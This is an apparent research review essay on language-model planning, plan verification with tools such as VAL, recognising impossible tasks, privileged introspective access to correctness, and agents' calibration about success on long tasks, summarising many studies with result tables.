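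The claim that language models can't plan is out of date. Of the 360 tasks that Corrêa and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best planner in the comparison, which solved 234.

Newer models have also become good at judging short plans. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked models whether plans from a standard test were valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4 per cent of the time, and GPT-5, even on a low reasoning setting, was right 99.6 per cent.

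An accuracy of 99.6 per cent is still a track record, like those the third view relies on, and it may not hold for longer plans. If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate per step, and the plans it judged averaged ten steps, it would judge a thousand-step plan without error only about two-thirds of the time. VAL would apply the same exact test to plans of either length. Corrêa and colleagues still used VAL to discard invalid plans, because even the best models offer no guarantee. Where someone has already written the rules, checking takes so little effort that there is hardly any reason to omit it.

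The 2024 argument therefore combined two claims that have not held up equally well. The claim that language models could not plan or criticise plans described the models of the time, but whether only a sound verifier can guarantee a plan's validity doesn't depend on how good the models are.

### Recognising that no plan exists

A plan verifier can't establish that a task is impossible. If it rejects a thousand plans, the next one might still work. Proving impossibility takes a search of every reachable state, or an argument that covers every plan. For example, no plan can put block A on B, B on C and C on A, because the tower would have no bottom. Planning researchers can produce and certify such proofs, but nobody would look for one until the language model proposing plans flags the task as possibly impossible.

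Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 blocks-world tasks impossible by adding a requirement to the goal. In 2024, o1-preview recognised 27 of them as impossible. It returned an empty plan for 19 and a complete but invalid plan for the other 54. When random strings replaced the usual names, it recognised 16 per cent of the impossible tasks and called 11.5 per cent of solvable ones impossible.

A more recent test covers more kinds of task, though not the newest models. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, from October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran 1,800 episodes in five domains: the blocks world, a robot with two grippers, deliveries, computer servers and hospital beds. Ten of the 50 tasks were impossible, for instance because the destination city had no truck. The researchers used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.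 They chose models without built-in reasoning because they were testing prompting methods designed for such models.

The models recognised an impossible task in 32 of 360 episodes, or 8.9 per cent. When they wrote the whole plan in advance, more than half of their successes came from a single task, in which the robot could never pick up a ball. In 1,440 episodes with solvable tasks, the models wrongly gave up only once. They seem to have been strongly inclined to attempt whatever they were asked to do, which would hide any doubts they had.

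Adding a critic didn't help. A second call to the same model reviewed each action before the agent performed it, but this critic had only the information the agent already had and couldn't inspect the state. Illegal actions ended 66 per cent of the solvable episodes with the critic and 67 per cent without it. None of the agents with a critic recognised an impossible task. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend using a sound validator to block illegal actions, but they didn't test whether agents would then recover.

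Stronger models do better, but unevenly. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) tested models on logic puzzles and on the 8-puzzle, in which tiles slide around a three-by-three frame and half of all arrangements are unreachable. The table gives the percentage of each kind of puzzle that the models answered correctly.

| Model | Impossible 8-puzzles | Solvable 8-puzzles | Impossible logic puzzles | Solvable logic puzzles |
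|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 98.0 | 28.9 | 91.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0 | 43.6 | 74.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 79.0 | 40.2 | 91.0 | 94.5 |

The scores on impossible puzzles can mislead if read alone, since a model that called every puzzle impossible would get 100 per cent. GPT-5.1 may have failed on solvable 8-puzzles by giving bad solutions or by wrongly calling them impossible. If it did the latter, its 98 per cent on the impossible ones is much less impressive. DeepSeek's results on the logic puzzles don't have this problem, because it did well on both the solvable and the impossible ones.

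Those puzzles include all the relevant facts in the question, but agents that use software tools often face tasks that are impossible because something they need is missing. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, had several models solve the same tasks, identified the tools that every successful attempt had used, and removed them. People who inspected a sample of the resulting 1,036 tasks agreed that over 94 per cent were impossible. Before starting each task, models had to decide whether it was feasible. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5 per cent of the tasks on average, and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9 per cent.

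Dividing the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate from 54.6 to 17.5 per cent. This rate counts only failures to stop, so part of the improvement could come from the agents stopping more often in general.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) similarly found that models detected explicit conflicts between requirements far more often than missing information. GPT-5 did best overall, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when a necessary tool was missing. A contradiction appears in the text, but to detect a missing tool, a model must work out what the task requires and compare that with the tools it has.

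### Valid according to which rules?

Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that a plan accepted by VAL is "guaranteed correct by its model". The words "by its model" matter, because all the checks described so far compare a plan with a given set of rules, and none tests whether those rules are true of the world. If VAL received the false rule that a block stays put on any top, it would always pass the plan that fails on rounded blocks, and its soundness proof would still be correct.

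| Check | An illegal step | A false rule |
|---|---|---|
| A general request for self-criticism | Often missed | Usually missed |
| Step-by-step self-criticism with the rules supplied | Usually found | Usually missed |
| VAL | Always found | Always missed |
| A trial on the real blocks | Found | Found, if the trial includes a case where the rule fails |

*Grading the Graders* (2026) makes the same point about checking in general, and examines what source of truth a verdict rests on. For example, the proof checker Lean can confirm every step of a proof, but if a language model also wrote the statement being proved, Lean can't check whether the statement is the intended one.

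Much therefore depends on who writes the rules. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model draft them and that human experts correct the draft once for each domain. The experts are essential. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language models wrote mostly valid PDDL code for one benchmark, but only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the descriptions had the right meaning. Even those can be no more accurate than the text the model translated.

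Ramani and colleagues encountered this problem when they added a formal check to GPT-5's judgement. GPT-5 translated each plan and its rules into a formal model, which a program called NuSMV then checked. Accuracy fell from 99.6 per cent, when GPT-5 judged the plans directly, to 95.9 per cent. NuSMV couldn't give a verdict on 6.9 per cent of the plans, and counting those as failures would lower accuracy to about 89 per cent. NuSMV checked the formal models exactly, but some of them passed without fully reflecting the original plan.

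With a verifier, a designer can test once whether a few rules are true, instead of asking whether each of the many plans that depend on them will work. The blocks world has only four actions, so a person can read them all.

Language models may be more useful for examining the rules than for applying them. A language model asked to find mistakes in the rules that allowed C to sit on itself might object to them, because it has learned about blocks from many other sources. Its objections would not be guaranteed to be correct, but they would draw on knowledge that the action model lacks.

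## Does an agent know its own reliability better than an outsider does?

A verifier needs written rules, but for many tasks, such as recalling when someone was born, nobody can write rules that settle the answer. Judging an agent's reliability on these tasks requires using its internal signals, as the second view proposes, or its track record, as the third does.

These views disagree about whether an agent has privileged access, meaning information about its own correctness that an outside observer cannot obtain. If an outsider who has studied the agent's past successes and failures can predict its next error as well as anything inside the agent can, introspection adds nothing to that record, and a developer could leave the assessment to a separate program. If the outsider does worse with the same record, the agent contains useful information that the record lacks.

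In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by training two language models on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model then predicted its own behaviour on new prompts better than the second did, which they took as evidence of privileged access. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) pointed out that two models also differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, so one may predict itself better without any introspection.

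Later results have been mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to judge claims about their own behaviour and each other's. For both models, the outsider judged the claims as well as the model itself did. These experiments were about behaviour in general, while self-assessment depends more narrowly on whether a model can tell when its answers will be right.

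### One predictor for many models

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) marked language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. They then trained models to predict which answers were right, using about 10,000 marked answers from each model being predicted. One version of the predictor saw only the question, and another also saw the answer. The table gives the AUROC for two large models.

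| Model being predicted | Predictor | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Itself | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Itself | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Qwen was much better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. But Qwen also scored higher on the test itself (83.5 per cent against 78.3), so it more often knew the right answer and could recognise a wrong one. Being able to check answers this way would hide any advantage Llama had from introspection. The question-only results are a fairer test because the models had no answer to check, and in those results Qwen and Llama predicted Llama's success about equally well.

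Even so, these results don't rule out a small advantage for models predicting themselves. Qwen was the better predictor of both models, but averaging over the two predictors cancels this difference. The average AUROC was 0.755 for models predicting themselves and 0.743 for models predicting each other. With about 3,500 test questions, a gap of about 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

Training might also have disturbed whatever self-knowledge the models had, so Xiao and colleagues compared five smaller models without that training. Mistral-7B was the worst of the five at judging its own answers, with an AUROC of 0.633, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.844 on the same answers.

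They then trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own. This general predictor predicted Qwen3-8B better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record (AUROC 0.867 against 0.835), and its calibration error was lower (0.021 against 0.035). The comparison was unequal because the general predictor had about eight times as many marked answers to learn from. But an outsider can collect records from any number of models, which is one practical attraction of the third view. The general predictor even beat a specialised one at predicting Phi-3-mini, whose records it had never seen (0.876 against 0.853).

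The predictor seems to have relied mainly on how hard the question was and how plausible the answer was, rather than on traits of particular models. In a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name from the training records lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

It was less reliable on a new set of questions. When Xiao and colleagues moved it from MMLU to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it still ranked answers well, but its calibration error was 0.105. Rescaling its probabilities using 5 per cent of the new data reduced the error to 0.031.

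### How agreement can hide private information

An outsider can match a model's self-prediction even when the model has private information. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and we want to predict which ones the target model gets right. A probe on the target's activations predicts correctly for 80 of them. A probe on the other model's activations predicts perfectly which questions that model gets right, and we use the same predictions for the target. If the two models are both right or both wrong on 80 of the questions, the second probe's predictions for the target are also correct 80 per cent of the time.

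| Questions | Number | Correct predictions, target's own probe | Correct predictions, outside probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right, or both wrong | 80 | 64 | 80 |
| Only one model right | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The two probes have equal totals, even though the outside probe's only information about the target is that it usually succeeds and fails on the same questions as the other model. The difference between the probes shows up only on questions where the models disagree.

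*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its success better than another model's do. The study used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of math problems (MATH and GSM1K). For each model, the researchers trained probes to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the model's own activations, recorded at the end of the question before it answered, and others used those of another model given the same question. Both kinds were trained on graded answers from the model whose success they were predicting, so the outsider had the same information about its past performance.

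On the full test sets, a model's own activations showed no general advantage over other models' activations in predicting its reliability. Gemma was an exception on factual questions, but its activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' reliability. This suggests that Gemma represented the questions better, not that it had special knowledge of itself.

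The two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then have learned to predict the opposite of the other model's result.

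A model's own activations now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but they gave no advantage in mathematics. More flexible, non-linear probes produced the same pattern.

### How much the disagreement test shows

The advantage on factual questions is often given as about 5 per cent, which means 5 per cent of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, not a 5-point increase. When the test added the larger Qwen-3-32B as a possible outsider, the three original models gained between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. Seven of the nine gains were statistically significant.

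The predictions on these questions were also poor in absolute terms. The published figures imply that a model's own probes had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. Using the best layer instead of the average raises this to about 0.53 to 0.59. So the model does have private information on the questions where outsiders do worst, but it would rarely be enough to decide whether to trust an answer.

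The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. In the invented table, that probe was right on none of the 20 disputed questions, much worse than guessing, because on those questions the other model's success is a sign of the target's failure. A real outside probe may have a milder form of this problem. If it had picked up signs of its own model's success, it would lose more accuracy on the disputed questions than the target's own probe. Ashuach and colleagues did find a larger drop for outside probes, and used it to argue that the disputed questions weren't just unusually hard, since difficulty should have harmed both kinds of probe equally. The result therefore shows that activations contain information specific to a model, but it probably overstates how much the target's own activations contribute.

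The researchers also trained probes on the output of an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. This outsider avoids the bias because it never answers the questions. On the full test sets, probes trained on a model's own activations did slightly better than the embedding probes on factual tasks but no better in mathematics. This agrees with the main result and doesn't depend on the disputed questions.

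### Why facts and mathematics might differ

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a model's private information comes from memory retrieval. Two models may have been trained on different amounts of text about the same footballer, so one may recall his birthplace while the other doesn't. The difficulty of a mathematical problem depends more on its structure, which any capable model can identify from the problem itself.

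The results for separate layers fit this explanation. On factual questions, the advantage first appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the model and then grew. In mathematics, no layer showed a consistent advantage. The evidence from MATH is stronger than that from GSM1K because each pair of models disagreed on more than 2,500 problems in MATH but only 142 to 216 in GSM1K.

If the private signal is a sign of retrieval, it can fail to distinguish a false association from a true memory, as Cheang and colleagues found. They measured the size of the activations at a person's name, a rough indication of how strongly the model represents that person. In the middle layers, the activations were about 5 per cent smaller when the model was more or less guessing than when it answered correctly. When it recalled a false association, they were about the same size as for correct answers.

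An outsider who can't see the activations can also estimate how likely retrieval is to succeed. In Cheang and colleagues' data, 94 per cent of answers about the least popular subjects were wrong and little more than guesses, compared with 34 per cent for the most popular. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which anyone can look up.

### What the question alone gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how much of a probe's success comes from the question. They used a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts, to predict whether the much larger LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The encoder had no access to LLaMA's activations or answers, but its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

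Some of the patterns that help predict whether a model will answer correctly are simple. A model that is good at science and weak at history will fail more often on history questions, and questions with two possible answers are easier to get right by luck. Some datasets also accept only one of several correct answers. For example, a model asked for Daniel Bernoulli's field might be marked wrong for any answer except "physics".

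To reduce the effect of subject, Seo and colleagues trained and tested the predictors on different subjects.

| Dataset | Test subjects | AUROC, question only | AUROC, LLaMA's activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short factual answers) | Same as in training | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel | New | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Explain (long answers) | Same as in training | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
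| Explain | New | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

Both predictors did worse on new subjects, so the probe, like the encoder, had been relying partly on subject. On ParaRel, the probe's lead over the encoder doubled, which suggests that internal signals can be most valuable when the outsider's record poorly matches the task. The lead shrank on long answers. These differences are best read as upper limits on privileged access, because a larger outsider might have extracted more from the question than the small encoder.

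In a related test, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns. Probes recovered 54 to 75 per cent of their above-chance performance from these words alone on the factual datasets, and 76 per cent on MATH, where a word like "eigenvalue" indicates an advanced topic. On GSM1K, which consists of everyday word problems, the probes fell to chance. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's code would pass its tests, so a fair test of a probe has to remove the effect of length.

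### What an outsider is allowed to see

Whether information counts as private also depends on what the outsider can observe. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, gave a predictor the prompt, the answer, its word probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers, then measured how much the model's activations added. When two models had to recall the identifiers of computer security weaknesses, the activations raised the AUROC by only 0.002 and 0.004. There was little room for improvement, since for one of the models the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. On multiple-choice questions the gains were 0.029 and 0.060, and the larger one fell to 0.039 when the predictor could also read the model's full answer.

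Activations may also reflect the model's own judgement of an answer rather than whether the answer is right. The two usually agree, so *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines cases where they conflict: correct answers that a model rejected when asked about them, and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu trained probes on mathematics questions and tested them on film questions, and vice versa, in four models. In all eight comparisons, even probes trained only on whether answers were correct tended to score the endorsed errors higher than the rejected correct answers. Lu chose cases where the models were confident in their judgements, so the result doesn't show how common such conflicts are. But it does mean that a signal can be specific to a model and still miss errors that the model judges to be correct. An outsider can often get the same judgement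 by asking the model.

### Larger models and agents

The advantage did not clearly grow with model size in Ashuach and colleagues' test. Qwen-3-32B gained 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA where models disagreed, and nothing on Mintaka. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found some evidence that size might help. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of their six models, was the only one whose activations predicted its success on trivia better than the text of the question did (0.826 against 0.759). But they did not test another large model as the outsider, which might have predicted its success just as well. The question remains open for the strongest current models, whose activations are usually available only to their developers.

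If an agent's private information comes from retrieval, its advantage over an outsider should depend on how much the task relies on memory. An agent that has to recall how an obscure software library works may have signs of success or failure that an outsider lacks. In the blocks world, the prompt contains all the rules, and the difficulty depends mainly on the number and arrangement of the blocks, which an outsider can see equally well.

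An outsider can also read an agent's written reasoning. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on a small model's activations during the first 48 tokens of its reasoning about logic puzzles, before it had stated an answer. The probe scored a correct attempt higher than an incorrect attempt at the same puzzle 74 per cent of the time, so it was detecting more than the puzzle's difficulty. But a second language model that read only those 48 tokens did about as well.

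## Can agents foresee failure on long tasks?

The evidence on privileged access comes mostly from single answers. An agent that repairs software or searches the web may take dozens of steps, and it can go wrong or recover at any of them. Foreseeing failure on such a task involves both recognising that the task is too hard and noticing that the current attempt is going badly. An agent can have one of these abilities without the other, and most tests measure both together.

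### Predicted and actual success

Kaddour and colleagues drew their 100 programming tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems. Solutions to these problems change an average of 107 lines across four files. A separate agent built on the same model did the rating. The brackets give 95 per cent intervals where the paper reports them.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the attempt | Predicted after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
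|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

All the average predictions were far too high. Every interval includes 0.5, so none of these ratings clearly separated successes from failures better than guessing would. Gemini's predictions before the attempts averaged 99 per cent, so they could hardly vary between tasks.

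A preference for their own work does not fully explain the agents' overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 patches (proposed code changes), GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74 per cent chance of success and Gemini's 51 per cent, but Gemini gave its own 72 per cent and GPT's 91 per cent. All four averages were too high.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found similar optimism on much shorter tasks. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 Python exercises, warning them that failure would have serious consequences. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the exercise while estimating its chances. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the exercises they would solve from those they wouldn't. Among the Claude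 models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to be better at making this distinction. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, so self-assessment doesn't always improve with general ability.

### Confidence during the work

Kaddour and colleagues also had the rating agent judge each attempt while it was under way.

| Model | Average prediction at 25% of the steps | At 50% | At 75% | AUROC at 25% | AUROC at 75% |
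|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Confidence fell by similar amounts on attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, so the falling averages don't show that the agents became more realistic. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successes (0.46) than on failures (0.38). Stopping its attempts when the rating dropped would have ended good and bad ones alike. Gemini's AUROC improved, but with only 22 successes this may be chance.

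Claude succeeded on 27 per cent of these tasks, so a well-calibrated rater would have averaged about 27 per cent at every stage, even as new evidence raised some ratings and lowered others. Instead, the average fell to 17 per cent, then rose to 61 per cent when the rater saw the finished patch rather than the work in progress.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models (counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two) attempt 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older collection of software problems. After every tool call, such as running a command, the agent estimated its own chance of eventual success. The researchers told the agent that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

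The models' confidence often rose as they worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination (AUROC) improved at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would go on to solve. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly rose on the other tasks too. Discrimination improved for most of the OpenAI models, but not for GPT-5.1 with reasoning. Overall, reasoning models did no better than the others.

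Both studies found that agents are overconfident on average and that seeing more of an attempt doesn't reliably improve their judgement, but their results differ on whether confidence rises or falls. In one, a separate agent looked for signs of confusion in the work, while in the other, the agent judged its own work. The tasks and most of the models also differed, and neither study varied these factors one at a time. A rule such as "stop when confidence drops below 40 per cent" could therefore work quite differently in the two setups.

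### Why confidence halfway through can mislead

An agent's confidence may apply to an approach it will soon abandon. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent looking for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70 per cent confidence, but this search failed. It then tried the Nobel Prize clue, and finally combined the clues and found the right man, Francis Bartels.

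Five open-weight models (Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6) attempted three sets of difficult research questions. The AUROC of their stated confidence averaged about 0.60 halfway through an attempt and 0.85 at the end. Confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome just before an agent's last change of direction, and became more informative afterwards. In the set with the most changes, agents switched direction an average of 8.5 times per attempt. The models were still overconfident at the end, when their average confidence was 65 per cent.

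Programming is a useful comparison because earlier commands change the files, making it harder to start afresh. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, agents switched approach less often than in one of the research sets. Halfway through the work, the AUROC was 0.72 for GLM-4.7, 0.78 for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 0.66 for Qwen3.5-27B. These figures fit the explanation, but they were already 0.66, 0.76 and 0.67 after a fifth of the work. Much of the signal may therefore have come from recognising hard tasks, and watching the attempt may have added little.

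### Asking a reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues tried to make the final review more critical by telling the rating agent to look for bugs before estimating the probability of success. One patch, which ultimately failed, was meant to add a missing identifier to search results in OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. It added one line to make the program fetch the identifier. The ordinary reviewer found this plausible and gave the patch an 85 per cent chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25 per cent because it noticed that a later function, which assembled the results, would still leave the identifier out.

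A 60-point drop was unusually large. The average drops were much smaller, and their effect depended on whether they were larger for bad patches than for good ones.

| Model | Average drop, successful patches | Average drop, failed patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

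GPT's ratings fell by about 0.12 in both groups. A uniform drop improves calibration but, like Platt scaling, can't improve discrimination, so there is no sign that the bug hunt found more of the real faults. The bug hunt also cost $0.52 per patch, more than twice the $0.23 for the ordinary review.

Gemini and Claude lowered their ratings more on failed patches than on successful ones, as a reviewer who had found real bugs would, but neither difference was statistically significant.

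### Small and large models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models. Each model read a task's instructions and estimated its chance of success before acting. It then attempted the task 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of its true ability than a single attempt. The tasks came from TBLite (100 tasks) and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks).

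| Model | Actual success, TBLite | Overconfidence | Actual success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |

The larger model seems to predict its own success more accurately, but part of its advantage comes from being better at the tasks. On TBLite, the three models' average predictions were fairly close, at roughly 80, 77 and 86 per cent, while their success rates ranged from 42 to 73 per cent. High predictions are less wrong for a model that usually succeeds. On one task, which involved logging in to a server, Qwen and GLM both predicted an 88 per cent chance of success, but GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

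The Brier scores on TBLite support this reading. GLM scored 0.21, Tmax about 0.30 and Qwen about 0.40. Each model would have scored better by giving its overall success rate as the forecast for every task, which would have produced scores of about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24.

Qwen sometimes foresaw failure. It gave itself an 18 per cent chance of solving a task that it solved in only one of 32 attempts. But when it reviewed the records of those attempts, it judged 31 of them successful. Seeing the work made its judgement worse, as it did for the rating agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study.

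### Newer models

In preliminary studies for *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents running on more recent models to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, then estimate their score from 0 to 100 on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and their estimates had little relation to their actual scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s when the true score was below 50.

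Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points, so agents are not always overconfident. But both it and GPT-5.6 Sol missed serious failures, guessing about 70 for their versions of the programming language PHP, which scored 7 and 14.5.

The main study asked three models to predict how long each of 222 tasks would take them. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and most were overestimates. But the forecasts increased roughly in proportion to the actual times, so these models could tell long tasks from short ones. This is a kind of foresight, but an agent will not necessarily fail a long task.

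### Training confidence on the final outcome

All the confidence ratings so far came from prompting. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to give better ratings. Earlier methods rewarded a model for judging whether a single answer or step was right. In a long task, several next steps may be reasonable, so Hathidara based the reward on the final outcome instead.

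At every step, the agent chooses an action and states its confidence, *c*, that the attempt will eventually succeed. When the attempt ends, the training program gives every step the same label *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It then scores each stated confidence with a reversed Brier score:

reward = 1 − (*c* − *y*)²

As with the ordinary Brier score, the agent does best by stating the true chance.

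The agent attempts each task six times, and the program compares each attempt with the average of the six:

training signal = (outcome − average outcome) + (reward − average reward)

The part about outcomes encourages actions that lead to success, and the part about rewards encourages accurate confidence. The reward also includes smaller terms for stating confidence in the required format and for not bunching ratings together or at the ends of the scale.

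Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on recorded attempts at household chores (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The AUROC of the model's confidence rose in all three environments.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Using only step number and output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
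| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

Such gains can be misleading, as the last column shows. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a late step is more likely to belong to a failure. A formula that used only the step number and output length beat the trained agent in two environments. When Hathidara removed the influence of these two factors, the trained agent's AUROC was still 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, compared with about 0.5 before training. The agent had therefore learned something beyond step number and output length.

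In a second experiment, the agent trained on its own live attempts at household chores. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of the improvement came from learning that it usually failed, since its average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. But it also became better at ranking its early steps. Among the 10 per cent of early steps in which it was most confident, the share that belonged to successful attempts rose from 49 per cent to between 56 and 66 per cent. The agent's success rate on the chores stayed at about 20 per cent.

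### Hard tasks and bad attempts

An agent can discriminate well without knowing anything about how an attempt is going. Suppose it makes six attempts at each of two blocks-world tasks and succeeds five times on the easy one and once on the hard one. It rates its chance of success at 0.83 on every easy attempt and 0.17 on every hard one. These ratings are perfectly calibrated, and their AUROC is 0.83. But if we compare only attempts at the same task, the AUROC is 0.5, because the agent gives the same rating to its successes and failures.

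Hathidara therefore calculated AUROC in several ways. Comparing average confidence across tasks measures whether the agent recognises hard ones. Comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, and comparing them at the same step also removes the effect of how far the agent has got. The table gives the AUROC range for four versions of the reward in the live household experiment.

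| Comparison | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts, first step | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |
| All attempts, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within the same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Within the same task and at the same step, all steps | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

The clearest change was at the first step, before the agent received any response to its actions. In one test, the untrained agent stated exactly 0.50 at this step on all 64 tasks when it always chose its most likely output. The trained agent already gave lower ratings to many of the tasks it would fail. Training did not clearly improve its ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

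The training procedure helps explain this. If all six attempts at a task fail, the ones with lower confidence receive higher rewards, so the agent learns to be less confident about that task from the start. It has no successful attempt in the group to learn from.

Even the improvement on tasks was mainly in timing. After a few steps, the untrained agent could already rank tasks well by its chance of success. If it had attempted only the half it was most confident about early on, it would have succeeded on 36 per cent of them, and none of the trained versions did better.

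These results don't show that foresight about attempts is impossible to learn. The before-and-after comparisons within tasks used only 7 to 13 tasks, and the model was small and old. In TextWorld, this kind of foresight improved significantly over the first three steps. But the trained agent's AUROC there was only 0.506, and a version Hathidara trained without a reward for accuracy reached 0.517.

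The distinction also matters for the newest models because their results vary a lot between attempts. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once in five attempts on 47 tasks, but in all five attempts on only 9. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 36 and 15. An agent that judged only a task's difficulty could not have picked out the attempts that earned full marks on the other 38 tasks for Claude and 21 for GPT.

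### Implications for the four views

A record of past performance could supply much of what Hathidara's agent learned. If the agent mainly recognises which tasks it tends to fail, an outside program given the same results might recognise them too, which would fit the third view. The only outside predictor Hathidara tested was a simple formula based on step number and length. Agents can also learn from a record without retraining. In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues let models accept or decline paid tasks, and some models became less overconfident after seeing their own failures.

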